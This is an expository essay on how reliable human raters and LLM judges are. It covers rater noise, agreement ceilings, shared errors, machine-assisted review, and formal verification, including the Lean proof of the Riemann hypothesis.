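If a rater judges correct and wrong outputs equally well, and is right with probability p, they accept a share p of the correct outputs and 1 − p of the wrong ones. The measured gap between two systems is therefore, on average, the true gap multiplied by 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for raters who are right 90% of the time and 0.2 for raters who are right 60% of the time. If one system is correct 10 percentage points more often than another, the more accurate raters will show an average gap of 8 points and the less accurate raters a gap of 2.

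The number of ratings needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap's size. Since 0.8 is four times 0.2, a study using the 60% raters needs about 16 times as many ratings. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for pairwise comparisons. For a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 2.63 / d² judgements, where d is the distance between the preference rate and 50%.

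Suppose that system B really gives the better answer to 60% of prompts. Raters with 90% accuracy will choose B 58% of the time, so d is 0.08 and the study needs about 410 judgements. Raters with 60% accuracy will choose B only 52% of the time, so the study needs about 6,600.

Small margins are common. Lee examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had a preference rate within 10 points of an even split. On a similar site for code, 41% of the comparisons were that close, even though users could see the results of running the code. We can't tell from the votes alone whether a near-tie means that the models are about equally good or that users couldn't tell which was better.

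If errors are random and there are plenty of outputs to rate, rating new outputs once is a more efficient use of ratings than rating the same ones three times. A majority vote of three raters who are each right 60% of the time has a shrinkage factor of about 0.30, compared with 0.20 for a single rater. That cuts the number of outputs needed by a little more than half, but each output takes three ratings, so the total number of ratings rises by about 37%.

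*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) analysed individual ratings from seven datasets and found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings of more items. This makes sense if the researcher also wants to measure how much opinions about an item vary, because a single rating can't show variation.

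Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that the best number of ratings per item depends on the data and the measure. They simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings of toxic comments, offensive texts and unsafe chatbot conversations. For the toxic comments, one rating per comment was enough when they scored the models against the most common answer, but about ten worked best when they compared whole distributions of answers. For the chatbot conversations, 40 ratings per item worked best even when they scored the models against the most common answer.

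Pandita and colleagues also found that calculations like Lee's can be too optimistic because the same people rate many items. If one strict rater judges 20 outputs, those 20 ratings aren't independent. The toxic comments were split into batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. When they took the batches into account, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

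### The ceiling on agreement with a pooled score

Similar arithmetic applies to scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for coherence. Here the reliability of a single rating, r, is the correlation one would expect between two raters' scores for the same items. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n ratings:

pooled reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.4 and there are three raters, pooled reliability is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. This is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of three.

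This limits how good an automatic metric can look. According to the attenuation formula, which *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) sets out,

observed correlation = correlation with noise-free scores × √(pooled reliability)

Even a metric that reproduced the noise-free scores exactly would correlate with the pooled ratings at only √0.67, or about 0.82. A metric that correlated at 0.70 with the noise-free scores would correlate with the pooled ratings at only 0.57.

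The next table shows how quickly the ceiling falls as the reliability of a single rating (r) decreases. The last column gives the number of raters needed to reach a pooled reliability of 0.75. It is calculated as 3 × (1 − r) / r, rounded up, a rule from *PainterBench* (2026), a test of language models' drawings.

| Reliability of one rating | Pooled reliability, three raters | Highest possible correlation | Raters needed for 0.75 |
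|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 27 |

A metric can therefore seem less accurate on complex texts only because the ratings are less reliable. Suppose a metric's true correlation is 0.70 on both short and long summaries, but the reliability of a single rating is 0.6 for the short ones and 0.2 for the long ones. With three raters, the observed correlation would be 0.63 for the short summaries and 0.46 for the long ones.

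These ceilings are estimates, and a rough one shouldn't excuse a weak metric. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits LLM judges on work from different occupations, estimates a reliability of 0.093 for its human averages, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. But according to the paper, this estimate mixes differences between raters with differences between the tasks in each occupation, and it can't replace repeated ratings of the same response. Noise may also vary between items, for example if some texts are much harder to judge than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a version of the ceiling for this case.

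The "noise-free score" in these formulas is the average that infinitely many similar raters would give. If similar raters make similar mistakes, that average is wrong too.

### Errors that raters share

Keeping raters apart doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists causes that can push separate voters towards the same answer, including shared evidence, a shared way of thinking about the problem, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. It also notes that people who are usually right may still be wrong more often than not on particular kinds of question, such as a trial where seemingly honest witnesses are lying. A program that handles all the obvious inputs but fails on an unusual one can mislead a code reviewer in a similar way.

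Suppose 80% of the items are straightforward and each rater gets them right 90% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each rater gets those right only 20% of the time. A rater's overall accuracy is 76%. If errors were independent across the whole set, a majority of three would be right about 85% of the time, and a large panel almost always. But the majority of three gets about 97% of the straightforward items and 10% of the misleading ones, or 80% in total. Larger panels stay at about 80% because they are more likely to get the misleading items wrong.

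High reliability does not rule this out. In the programming experiment described earlier, the raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other and at 0.49 with the truth. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such raters would have a reliability of 0.84, which most researchers would consider good, but its correlation with the truth would be only 0.56. Adding more raters could raise that correlation to at most 0.62.

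Shared errors can also favour one system over another. Take two systems that are each correct on 60% of questions, and assume that raters accept 80% of the correct answers from both. Suppose they also accept 47% of the wrong answers from system A but 70% of those from system B, whose wrong answers are more persuasive. (The false positive rates are those that Wen and colleagues measured before and after extra training on their reading task, while the 80% is only an assumption.) The systems' scores would be

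- system A: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.67
- system B: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.76

System B appears 9 points better, although the two are equally accurate. Collecting more ratings would only make the false difference more statistically significant. A would have to be correct about 88% of the time to match B's score.

A majority vote could make the comparison even more misleading. If each rater independently had a 70% chance of accepting any given wrong answer from system B, a majority of three would accept 78% of its wrong answers. For A, the figure would fall slightly, from 47% to 46%. The majority would also accept more of the correct answers, about 90%, so A would score 72% and B 85%, and the false gap would grow from 9 points to 13. If instead some wrong answers fooled every rater and the rest fooled none, voting would not change the false positive rates.

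Researchers can correct such scores if they know how often raters accept correct and wrong answers from each system. Rearranging the relation from Collot and colleagues gives

true share correct = (score − false positive rate) / (share of correct answers accepted − false positive rate)

For system B, this gives (0.76 − 0.70) / (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.60, which is correct. But the denominator is only 0.10, so a 2-point error in the score would shift the corrected figure by 20 points. A correction based on system A's false positive rate would also be wrong for system B, so Collot and colleagues want the set of outputs with known answers to include outputs from several models.

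### When there is no error to remove

Jury theorems apply only to questions with a correct answer. If readers legitimately prefer different things, pooling exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose that 60% of readers prefer detailed answers, 40% prefer short ones, and system A always writes the more detailed answer. A majority of three randomly chosen readers would prefer system A on 64.8% of items. With a large enough panel, A would win nearly every item.

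If three independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. But if the raters differ in preference rather than making mistakes, the same increase overstates how many readers share the majority's preference, and a bigger panel overstates it further. A mean avoids this exaggeration but can produce a score that no rater would give. Perspectivists, who regard such variation as information, would report the distribution of ratings.

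### Agreement on code summaries, commit messages and readability

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He and colleagues examined how much disagreement pooled labels hide in software engineering by reanalysing three sets of ratings that earlier researchers had used to test LLM judges.

The code summaries came from Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Nine people with master's degrees in computing followed written guidelines to rate 1,163 summaries of long functions, with three people rating each summary. Crupi and colleagues had first considered an existing dataset of judgements by 226 developers but rejected it as a standard, partly because alpha for adequacy (how much of the important content a summary covers) was only about 0.2.

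The other two sets were 400 commit messages (notes developers attach to code changes) and 124 short pieces of Java code. Six volunteers rated how well each message described what changed and why, and nine computer science students rated the Java code for readability.

He and colleagues divided the items into three groups by how closely their raters agreed. They grouped code summaries by whether all three scores matched, two matched or none did, and commit messages by whether the highest and lowest scores were equal, one point apart or further apart. For readability, they grouped items by how many of the nine ratings matched the median. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, with each group's share of the items in brackets. The alphas for code summaries are averages over Java and Python.

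| Quality rated | All items | High consensus | Partial consensus | Low consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: adequacy | 0.75 | 1.00 (42%) | 0.54 (50%) | 0.01 (8%) |
| Summary: conciseness | 0.52 | 1.00 (54%) | 0.13 (42%) | −0.23 (4%) |
| Summary: fluency | 0.50 | 1.00 (39%) | 0.27 (53%) | −0.21 (8%) |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 1.00 (8.5%) | 0.76 (46.5%) | 0.24 (45%) |
| Commit message: why | 0.69 | 1.00 (21%) | 0.83 (29%) | 0.40 (50%) |
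| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.12 (45%) | −0.02 (7%) |

On half of the messages, at least two of the six raters gave "why" ratings that were two or more points apart on a five-point scale, even though the overall alpha of 0.69 looks respectable. A researcher who saw only the median rating for each message could not tell which messages had this much disagreement.

Agreement had to fall from left to right in the table because He and colleagues put items in the low-consensus group when their raters disagreed. The fall is not evidence that agreement collapses on hard items, since it would appear even if complexity had no effect. If three raters chose scores from 1 to 5 at random, all three would match on 4% of items and all three would differ on 48%. Sorting those items by consensus would produce an alpha of 1 in one group and a negative alpha in another, even though no item was harder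 than any other.

To test whether complexity lowers agreement, researchers would have to group items by something other than the ratings, such as the number of functions a rater has to read to understand a change. He and colleagues were studying a different question and didn't do this. The code summaries are also poorly suited to testing for an effect of length, because Crupi and colleagues chose the longest functions.

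The overall alphas aren't circular, but they don't support a simple link between agreement and complexity either. Adequacy is the only one of the three summary criteria that clearly requires a rater to understand the function, and it had the highest alpha. This may be partly because of how the scores were spread. For Java, all three raters gave the same score for conciseness on 64% of summaries and for adequacy on 51%, yet alpha was 0.54 for conciseness and 0.81 for adequacy. This would happen if most summaries got similar marks for conciseness, since matches would then often be due to chance.

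Readability had the lowest alpha, 0.23, although the pieces of code were short. Crupi and colleagues had rejected the older dataset at about that level of agreement. People may legitimately differ about what makes code readable, but the students may also have been inconsistent, and one round of ratings isn't enough to tell which.

### Comparing a judge with a held-out rater

He and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether LLM judges had been compared fairly with people. Researchers usually compare a judge's agreement with the pooled label to the agreement between individual raters. This favours the judge, because a pooled label contains less random error than one person's rating and is therefore easier to agree with.

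*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a study in which 80 trained raters scored the same recordings of spoken English for fluency. A single rating had a reliability of 0.371, and the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979. One rater's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the panel's, while a perfect scoring program could have reached 0.99, so a program can beat a single rater and still be far from perfect.

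For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues held out each rater in turn, paired that person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings, and calculated one alpha from all the pairs. This made a large difference for commit messages. On the half of the messages where raters agreed least about "why", the raters' alpha was 0.40 with one another but 0.57 when each was held out and compared with the median of the others. GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, so its apparent lead over a human rater shrank from 0.23 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

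This comparison is still flawed because the held-out rater's own scores helped decide which messages counted as contested, while GPT-4's did not. Selecting items on which certain people disagree guarantees that those people will show low agreement on them. Elangovan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a judge that answers at random. On yes/no questions where two people give opposite answers, the two never agree with each other, but the random judge agrees with each of them half the time.

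He and colleagues used two controls for this. For the commit messages, they used three of the six raters to sort the messages and the other three to measure agreement, and repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first three. GPT-4's lead on the contested "why" ratings shrank to 0.03.

The code summaries had too few raters for that, so He and colleagues replaced the model judge with a held-out human rater. They counted a summary as contested if the other two raters disagreed about it, and compared the held-out rater with those two. On contested ratings of adequacy, the held-out rater appeared to beat the others by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was 0.26 and 0.30. Since a human rater showed a larger lead under the same test, the model's lead is no evidence that it judged disputed summaries better than people.

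Sorting commit messages by consensus also inflates agreement in the high-consensus group, where alpha is 1.00 by definition. When He and colleagues let five raters choose those messages and tested the sixth, alpha was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why".

In all nine comparisons over all items, the held-out raters agreed with their panels more closely than the best judge from each original study did, although the difference for readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better than the original judges. But these comparisons measure agreement with other raters, not correctness, so a judge that noticed an error the whole panel had missed would score lower for it.

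The same limitation applies to a summary score that He and colleagues propose, called Human-Ceiling Agreement. It compares a judge with the individual ratings instead of a pooled label, and it is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge that is as close to the raters as they are to each other. Each item's weight is

weight = average distance of a random score from the ratings − average distance between the ratings

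or zero if that is negative. If all five scores are equally common overall, a summary rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. The summary rated 2, 3 and 5 in the earlier example would have no weight at all.

This sensibly stops a judge from gaining or losing much on items where the raters give little guidance. But if raters disagree mainly on complex items, the score will mostly measure the judge's performance on simple ones. A unanimous mistake also gets as much weight as a unanimous correct answer.

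### Telling the three apart

Repeated ratings can separate random error from stable differences between people. Suppose a rater's scores correlate at 0.7 with their own scores a month later, but at 0.4 with another rater's. If the rater doesn't remember the old scores, about 30% of the variation in single ratings is random error, because it changes from one occasion to the next. Another 30% is stable but particular to the rater, and 40% is common to both raters.

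The part of a rating that is stable but particular to one rater could come from legitimate standards or from a lasting misunderstanding of the guidelines. The part that both raters share could come from the real quality of the outputs or from errors they both make. Repeating the ratings can't resolve either question, because a rater who always overlooks the same kind of bug will be consistent.

Discussion helps with the personal part, because raters usually correct an oversight once a colleague points it out but are more likely to keep a legitimate difference of opinion. The English teachers who rated short stories settled most of their worst disputes by discussing them. One of them may simply have given in, though, so it's better for raters to score alone, discuss, and then score again in private.

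The order also matters because ratings are no longer independent evidence once raters have discussed them. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two raters practised on 36 items and discussed the rubric, then each scored 528 items alone. They met only afterwards, to resolve the 100 items on which their scores differed by more than a set amount. For the other 428, the researchers averaged the two independent scores.

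That procedure can correct slips and expose vague criteria, but nobody reviewed the items on which the two raters had agreed. On a hard task, raters can agree on many wrong answers. Two raters who are each 60% accurate on yes/no questions and err independently will agree on 52% of the items, and 31% of their shared verdicts will be wrong. If they tend to err on the same items, they'll agree more often and a higher percentage of their shared verdicts will be wrong.

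To find errors that raters share, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on those raters' habits, such as planted mistakes or test results. They need it for items the raters agree on as well as those they dispute. They also need to check the tests themselves. Crupi and colleagues examined 210 Java problems whose reference solutions passed the tests and found that, for 26 of them, a function that did nothing useful also passed.

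## Whether machines can replace or assist human raters

Human raters tire, skip lines and trust confident prose. A machine without these weaknesses could do better on complex judgements, but this is hard to show because researchers usually validate LLM judges against human labels, and the reliability of those labels is in doubt.

Suppose the human labels for 100 yes/no questions are right on 80, and a machine judge matches 80 of the labels. The judge could be right on every question, having disagreed only with the 20 wrong labels. It could also be right on only 60, having repeated all 20 of the raters' mistakes and added 20 of its own. A judge that copied every label would match all 100, while a judge that answered every question correctly would match only 80.

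The range of possible accuracy for a machine judge narrows when the human labels are good. If 98 of 100 labels are right and the judge matches 98 of them, the judge must be right on at least 96 questions. Human labels are most accurate on simple tasks, so they are most useful for validating judges there, where there is the least need to replace people.

### Translation metrics ranked alongside people

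One partial remedy is to score people and machines against the same standard. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) did this in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, using test sets in which several groups of people had rated the same translations. They treated one group's professional error marks as the gold standard, then measured how closely the other groups and the automatic metrics matched it. They kept only segments for which they could form groups with no shared members, because anyone in two groups would have inflated the human scores.

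The table shows how well people and metrics ranked whole translation systems, and how well they ranked different translations of the same segment. Higher scores are better. Each score is for the best of the remaining human groups or the best metric in the paper's main results.

| Test set | Systems: people | Systems: metric | Single translations: people | Single translations: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
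| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

Human raters scored higher than the metrics in every 2020 comparison. From 2022 on, a metric scored higher than the human raters in eight of the ten comparisons, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The 2024 comparison is also uneven, because the only other human group used a less detailed method than the one used to produce the gold standard.

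Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that metrics have reached human level. Their measure for single translations may favour metrics, which give finely graded scores, over people, who choose from a few fixed values. Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. On the 2023 English–German set, which had only 145 segments, most of the human groups did not rank systems statistically significantly better than simple metrics such as BLEU.

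The translations may also have been too easy to judge. One metric that assesses only fluency did as well as the 2024 human group at ranking systems, and better at ranking single translations. Since it did this without checking whether the meaning was right, the translations probably differed little in meaning, which makes the test weak evidence about harder judgements.

Even when a metric clearly beats a second group of professionals, the reason may be either that it judges better or that its scores resemble those of the particular people who made the gold standard. Proietti and colleagues cite an earlier study that reached exceptionally high agreement by fitting a metric to the raters. A win therefore shows that the metric could stand in for another rater of the same kind, which may be enough to rank systems cheaply. It does not show that the metric is more accurate than people.

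Automatic metrics can also outperform human raters because a single human rating is noisy. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) compares automatic metrics with a human reference score on three sets of rated image captions. Three automatic judges that had never trained on these ratings did significantly better than the human reference on two of the sets, but none did on the third. The paper therefore treats the human score as a reference point, not an upper limit. It also recommends ranking a trained metric only if its training data contained none of the test items.

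A machine judge could also match one human standard and fail another. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different ways of collecting and scoring human judgements ranked translation systems inconsistently. It also found that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy, whereas the professionals in the study by Freitag and colleagues had preferred every human translation to every machine one.

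A metric's past performance may not carry over to new material either. Developers build most translation metrics on data from the same annual competition. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues collected 18,800 human error marks to test metrics on other kinds of text. Their paper, *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reports that people disagree with the metrics on those texts.

### Replacing one rater in software studies

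Ahmed and colleagues tested a smaller substitution, in which a model replaces only one of the human ratings for an item. They gave six language models a few worked examples and nearly the same instructions as the original raters. They then replaced one randomly chosen human rating per item with GPT-4's answer, on a growing share of the items, and recalculated alpha. They counted the replacement as safe if alpha stayed within the range expected from human ratings alone.

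On seven of the ten tasks, GPT-4 could supply one rating for every item. Those tasks were to judge whether code summaries are accurate, complete and concise, whether a variable's name suits its value, and whether two functions have the same goals, operations and effects. On the other three, it could do so only for the 50% to 60% of items on which it was most confident. The table compares average alphas for five of the tasks. The figures involving models come from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

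| Question | Two people | Person and model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this code summary accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Does it contain only necessary information? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a sentence state a cause and effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Did a code change resolve a warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A model can pass this test without being a good judge. People agreed so little about conciseness that one more conflicting rating could hardly lower alpha. The result for functions' goals is more impressive because the model had to match the ratings of people who agreed closely.

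The models agreed with each other about code summaries far more than people did. A panel of only models would therefore look very reliable even if its verdicts were wrong, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against replacing more than one human rater with a model.

The researchers nevertheless suggest using agreement between models as an easy first check on whether a task suits models. Across the ten tasks, agreement between models correlated at 0.65 with agreement between models and people. They propose replacing one human rating per item with a model's when agreement between models exceeds 0.5. The check failed for conciseness, where the models agreed with each other at 0.74 but with people at only 0.21.

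The models did worst on static-analysis warnings, one of the tasks on which people agreed most. Missing information may explain part of the gap. People could look up a project's history, while the models, which were from 2024, received the code changes in a long prompt and couldn't search the project. An agent that can search it today might do much better, but the result shows that models can do badly on a task that people can manage.

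The savings were modest, ranging from 9% of the human work when replacing one of eleven ratings to a third when replacing one of three. Ahmed and colleagues also considered using no human raters for the items on which GPT-4 was most confident. Except when comparing functions, the model sometimes contradicted the human majority even on the 10% of items where it was most confident.

### Judging code against its tests

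Tests let researchers check an LLM judge without relying on human opinion. Crupi and colleagues had eight language models judge 2,686 functions, some written by people and the rest by the same models. The models saw each function's code and a description of what it should do, but couldn't run the code.

GPT-4-turbo did best, but its verdicts agreed only weakly with the test results, with a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones, compared with 46% and 35% for Python. By Collot and colleagues' relation, such a judge would shrink the measured difference between two systems to 22% of its true size for Java and 11% for Python.

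Some functions relied on other code that the judges couldn't see. Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only functions without such dependencies, and the judges did no better. The researchers also examined a sample of the wrong functions that judges had accepted. The most common reason for the mistake (37%) was that the judge had missed the faulty behaviour.

They also tested whether the judges understood the code they had correctly accepted. For each of 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved, they made one version with a bug and another that looked slightly different but did the same thing. Each model rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% of those in Python, so it may have rejected some of the buggy versions just because the code had been altered.

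Crupi and colleagues report that the judges underestimated code written by people and overestimated code written by models. Part of this contrast follows from how they selected the functions. They kept only problems for which the human solution passed the tests, so a judge could underestimate the human code but never overestimate it. But GPT-4-turbo accepted only about 53% of the human Java solutions, compared with 72% of all correct Java functions. This gap could reflect a bias towards machine-written code. It could also reflect difficulty, because the human solutions covered every problem, whereas the correct machine-written functions covered only problems that a model had solved.

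No people judged the same functions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have done better. GPT-4-turbo is also far behind current models. The result mainly shows why a model needs to be validated on each task it will judge. The same model reached an alpha of 0.58 to 0.63 with the median human rating on whether code summaries covered the important content, so a researcher who had tested it only on summaries might have trusted it to judge the code as well.

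### Whether machine judges also weaken with complexity

*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) addresses this question more directly than most studies of human raters do, because the researchers graded complexity before looking at the scores. They sorted 300 Python functions mainly by the number of independent paths through the code and by how deeply the loops and conditions were nested. Two models then had to predict what each function would return for a given input.

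| Model | Low complexity | Medium | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 94% | 80% | 53% |
| CodeLlama | 87% | 69% | 47% |

For 60 of the functions, the two models also answered questions about what the function was for, what a variable did, or how an unusual case would turn out. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy fell from 100% on the simplest functions to 75% on the most complex, and CodeLlama's fell from 90% to 60%.

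Complexity may not account for the whole decline. All the functions in the low band came from three benchmarks, and all those in the high band came from two others. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how unusual their problems are or how often similar code appeared in the models' training data. Both models date from before 2025 and had to give the return value without writing out any reasoning. Predicting an output is also only part of judging whether a program is correct. The experiment is good evidence that older models lost accuracy on complex code, but it doesn't measure how well today's models judge code.

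*Beyond Prompts* (2026) shows that language-model judges still have trouble with subtle errors in translation. It compares the errors marked by three LLM evaluators with those marked by people. The evaluators found 20% to 26% of the errors that people had marked, and 40% to 55% of their own marks matched a human one. For serious errors, they found 39% to 48%, and 51% to 62% of their marks matched. When choosing the better of two translations, they agreed with the human scores about 60% of the time.

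The evaluators' overall F1 was low, between 0.27 and 0.36, but professional translators in the study by Riley and colleagues scored only 0.31 to 0.35 against each other. The comparison is rough because the texts and calculations differ. The professionals also missed many errors, so some of the evaluators' unmatched marks may be real errors that no person had noticed.

### Machine advice for human raters

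A machine can also point out possible errors and leave the verdict to a person. This could be especially useful on complex tasks, because confirming an error is often much easier than finding it, as with the faulty pylint problem in SWE-bench Verified.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that model-written critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms, so their main contribution was to reject the model's false reports.

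In 2025, Riley and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for translation, asking professionals to edit marks made by other people and by two automatic systems. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, a trade-press account of the study, quotes their conclusion that marks from good automatic systems improved the quality of ratings "at no additional human annotation cost". Each translation still needed only one round of human work, because a professional edited the machine's marks instead of starting from nothing.

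Reviewers may accept wrong advice. In the same study, they left 13% to 25% of deliberately false marks unchanged. For a rough comparison of the benefit and the risk, suppose a set of translations contains 100 errors and the best evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* marks errors before reviewers see the translations. At its measured rates, it would mark about 26 of the errors and make about 22 false marks. If reviewers would have missed 40% of those 26 errors on their own, they would find about ten more with its help. If they kept false marks at the rates above, three to six false marks would remain.

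On those assumptions, the advice is worth having. But a real machine's false marks may be more convincing than planted ones, and the machine may mostly find errors that people would have found anyway. Reviewers may also stop searching once they have dealt with the machine's marks, and so find fewer of the other 74 errors than they would have alone.

A machine's advice is safest when the rater can check it. A programmer can test a claim that a function crashes on an empty list by running the function on one. A claim that a medical answer omits an important warning is harder to check, and a rater without medical knowledge has to decide whether to trust the machine.

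Assisted ratings are also a poor standard for testing similar machines. If raters start from a model's marks and overlook the same errors as the model, the agreement between their labels and a judge built on that model will overstate the judge's accuracy. This is a reason to have some raters work without machine help, even if assisted raters do better overall. According to Slator, the study suggests having people review human marks when building test sets for automatic metrics.

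### Tests and their limits

Confident wording and tidy code don't affect the result of a test, but people have to choose the inputs and expected results, and they make mistakes. In the benchmark that Crupi and colleagues used, a useless function could pass some of the tests, and the reference solutions to 59 of the 460 problems failed their own tests.

A formal proof covers every permitted input, but the specification it relies on can have gaps. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice if that requirement is missing.

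### A proof too long for people to read

This division of labour received an extreme test in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. No panel of raters could have read it carefully in a reasonable time, but the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day.

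The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted that export. Two of the checkers each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. These extra checks matter because Lean itself has had a bug that could have let a false proof through.

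Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged many of the checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with an AI coding tool, but the verdict came from programs that follow fixed rules and that anyone can run again, not from an LLM judge's opinion.

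None of this would have mattered if the code had proved the wrong claim. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked. The statement existed before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof succeed. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People therefore had to judge a short statement and the definitions behind it, and machines could check the 17 million lines.

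People can still get the statement of a theorem wrong when Lean checks the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero makes the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

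A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. If someone excluded zero but wrote "n equals 3" instead of "n is at least 3", a valid proof would establish only one case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Readers can also overestimate what a paper's proof code establishes. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

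Some formal statements are themselves complex. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. To understand what the code proves, a person has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the catalogue. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

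Most qualities of prose can't be checked this way. A program can compare the temperature in a weather report with the data behind it, but it can't prove that the report is clear or that its emphasis won't mislead readers. Before it could, someone would have to define "clear" and "misleading" precisely enough to cover every report, and people would have to judge whether the definitions were right.
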